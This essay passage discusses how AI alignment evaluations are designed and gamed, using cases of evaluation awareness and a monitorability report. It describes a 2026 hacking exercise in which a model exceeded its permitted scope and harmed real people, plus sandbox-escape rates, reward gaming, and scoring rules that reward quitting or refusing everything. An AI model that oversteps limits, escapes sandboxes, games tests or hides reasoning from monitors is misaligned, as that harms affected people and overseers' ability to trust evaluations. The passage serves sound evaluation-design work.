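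Fable 5.2 also had the lowest cheating rate on a wider set of such tasks, about 10 percent compared with 30 percent for the next-best model. But it did exploit a weak scoring rule in an ordinary benchmark task that nobody had built as a trap. Traps may share features that a model can recognize, like the full stop in the invented contest on threats. A model that had learned those features would look honest on every test made the same way.

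Recognising a test can also make behaviour worse. In a hacking exercise run by AISI in 2026, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately left internet access on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the exercise in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning treats the situation as a simulation.

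Good behaviour is weaker evidence when the model recognises the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models did better than Mythos 5 in this kind of test because they were better trained or because they were aware of being tested. Either could explain a lower rate of bad behaviour. To tell which does, testers would have to vary the signs of a test, as peralice did, and see whether the improvement remains.

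Testers often look for awareness of being tested in a model's written reasoning, which is becoming less informative. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated. For example, 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing down any steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could do this only for six-minute problems. A model that can do this could presumably also recognise a test without writing that down.

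### When the developer runs the contest

In most competitions, the organisers write the test and other people try to pass it. An AI company often writes an alignment evaluation, runs it on its own model, reports the result and decides whether to release the model. The competitor with the most to gain from a good result is then also choosing the tests and prompts. Malmqvist's table shows how much the choice of prompt can change the result.

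Outside review helps, but it has limits. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August 2026 report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut passages, but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause it, but they found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

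The reviewers accepted the company's conclusion but did not consider its alignment tests sufficient grounds for it. This matters for future models because an argument from limited capability weakens as models become more capable. Anthropic also acknowledges, as a limitation of its case, that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

METR had extensive non-public data for the second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which again agrees that catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This threshold resembles LHCb's guard tests in that the party being tested has an interest in a favorable result. The disagreement doesn't show that Anthropic skewed its result, since people can honestly disagree about whether something as hard to measure as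 research ability has crossed a threshold.

### A contest for finding misalignment

A developer can also invite outsiders to look for bad behaviour. In August 2025 OpenAI held a contest on Kaggle for gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights it had just published. Participants wrote up harmful behaviour that nobody had reported before, and a panel of judges, rather than a formula, chose the winners.

There appears to be no public account of anyone exploiting the judging, but the format does have weak points. Participants gain by producing striking examples, and one sentence in a prompt may be enough to do so, so the judges have to decide how much of the behaviour comes from the model and how much from the prompt. As in Gray Swan's contest, participants have no reason to challenge a finding that the judges wrongly accepted. Because nobody wins a prize for reporting that a model behaved well, the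 winning entries can show that a behaviour is possible but not how common it is.

### Scoring an agent

Consider an invented test in which an agent has 20 office tasks to do without breaking any rules, such as not opening private files. A designer might copy CARLA's old formula:

score = 100 · (tasks completed / 20) · 0.5^(violations).

Suppose the agent can complete every task, but breaks a rule in a random fifth of them. Each further task then multiplies the expected penalty factor by 0.8 + 0.2 · 0.5 = 0.9, so the expected score after n tasks is

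S(n) = 5n · 0.9^n.

After n tasks, doing one more raises the expected score only if 0.9 · (n + 1) / n is greater than 1, which means n is below 9. An agent that quits after nine tasks has an expected score of 17.4 points, compared with 12.2 for one that finishes all 20. With this penalty, any agent that breaks a rule in more than a tenth of its tasks gets a higher expected score by quitting early.

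A designer worried about safety might drop the completion term and count only violations. An agent that refuses everything then gets a perfect result. The table adds a careful agent that declines eight tasks and breaks a rule in 5 percent of the others:

| Agent | Tasks completed | Expected violations | Violations per task tried | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing (baseline) | 0 | 0 | none tried | 0 |
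| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | none tried | 0 |
| Quits after nine tasks | 9 | 1.8 | 0.20 | 17.4 |
| Same agent, finishes | 20 | 4.0 | 0.20 | 12.2 |
| Careful agent | 12 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 44.3 |

The do-nothing baseline makes the refusing agent easy to identify, because their results match in every column. It also shows that a count of violations isn't enough on its own, because doing nothing ranks first. Separate columns make it possible to identify the agent that quits. That agent breaks rules as often per task as the agent that finishes, so it scores higher because it does less, not because it works more safely.

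A guard test that required at least 12 completed tasks would help only a little. The agent would quit after 12 for an expected score of 16.9 points, still more than it would get for finishing.

The careful agent also needs checking, because it might have declined the hard tasks and attempted only the easy ones. Testers can compare two agents on the tasks both attempted. They can also include tasks that nobody can complete without breaking a rule, where the right response is to stop and explain why. If four of the 20 tasks are like this, the agent that refuses everything gets those four right and fails the other 16, while an agent that never stops fails the four.

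In real evaluations, the results depend on how testers count refusals. 凤凰网 reports that Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45 percent of its attempts in AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, a closed environment that the models were told to break out of. That figure leaves out refusals, which made up 64 percent of the model's runs across the whole test. If refusals were equally common in the weakest sandbox, the model escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs there. Readers need both figures, because the 45 percent is more relevant to the risk from a model that has stopped refusing, while the 16 percent is more relevant to how often this model would escape on request.

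### Rules for designing an evaluation

The rules below come from cases already described. "Evidence" means someone has observed the problem, or the benefit of the remedy, in language models. "Analogy" means the only support comes from competitions between other kinds of system or from arithmetic.

| Rule | Case | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Report completed tasks, refusals and violations separately | Parked cars in CARLA; models that left the game in Malmqvist's test | Evidence that models quit; analogy for the remedy |
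| Run a do-nothing agent and don't rely on any score that it tops | Power-grid contests | Analogy |
| Give the model an honest way to stop | Faulty unit test of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues | Evidence: it reduced gaming substantially |
| Check that better answers get higher scores | Ganesan's reversed scale | Evidence of the problem; remedy untested |
| Give no credit for answers that only look nearly valid | Ganesan's quantum code | Evidence |
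| Read the records, and don't rely on the model's own account | AISI's hacking tests | Evidence |
| Vary the signs of a test and report how behaviour changes | Fable 5.2 | Evidence from one tentative experiment |
| Let attackers who know how a monitor works try to defeat it | The 2017 tournament on adversarial images | Analogy |
| Build the final test from a different source | Facebook's internet deepfakes | Analogy |
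| Keep one test out of all earlier decisions | LHCb's guard tests | Analogy |

Replacing the formula with human judges also has a limit, because the judges see only part of what a system does. The Minecraft judges couldn't see how an agent had learned, and people who judge a language model miss whatever its visible reasoning leaves out.

The last rule is the hardest to keep. When a model fails the reserved test, its developer will want to find out why and fix the problem. Once the developer has retrained the model in response, the test has influenced training, and a pass means less than it would have the first time. CARLA and Kaggle can use a secret test for a whole season because they only rank the entries and don't have to fix them. A developer would need a new reserved test after every failure, preferably written by people who hadn't seen the fix.
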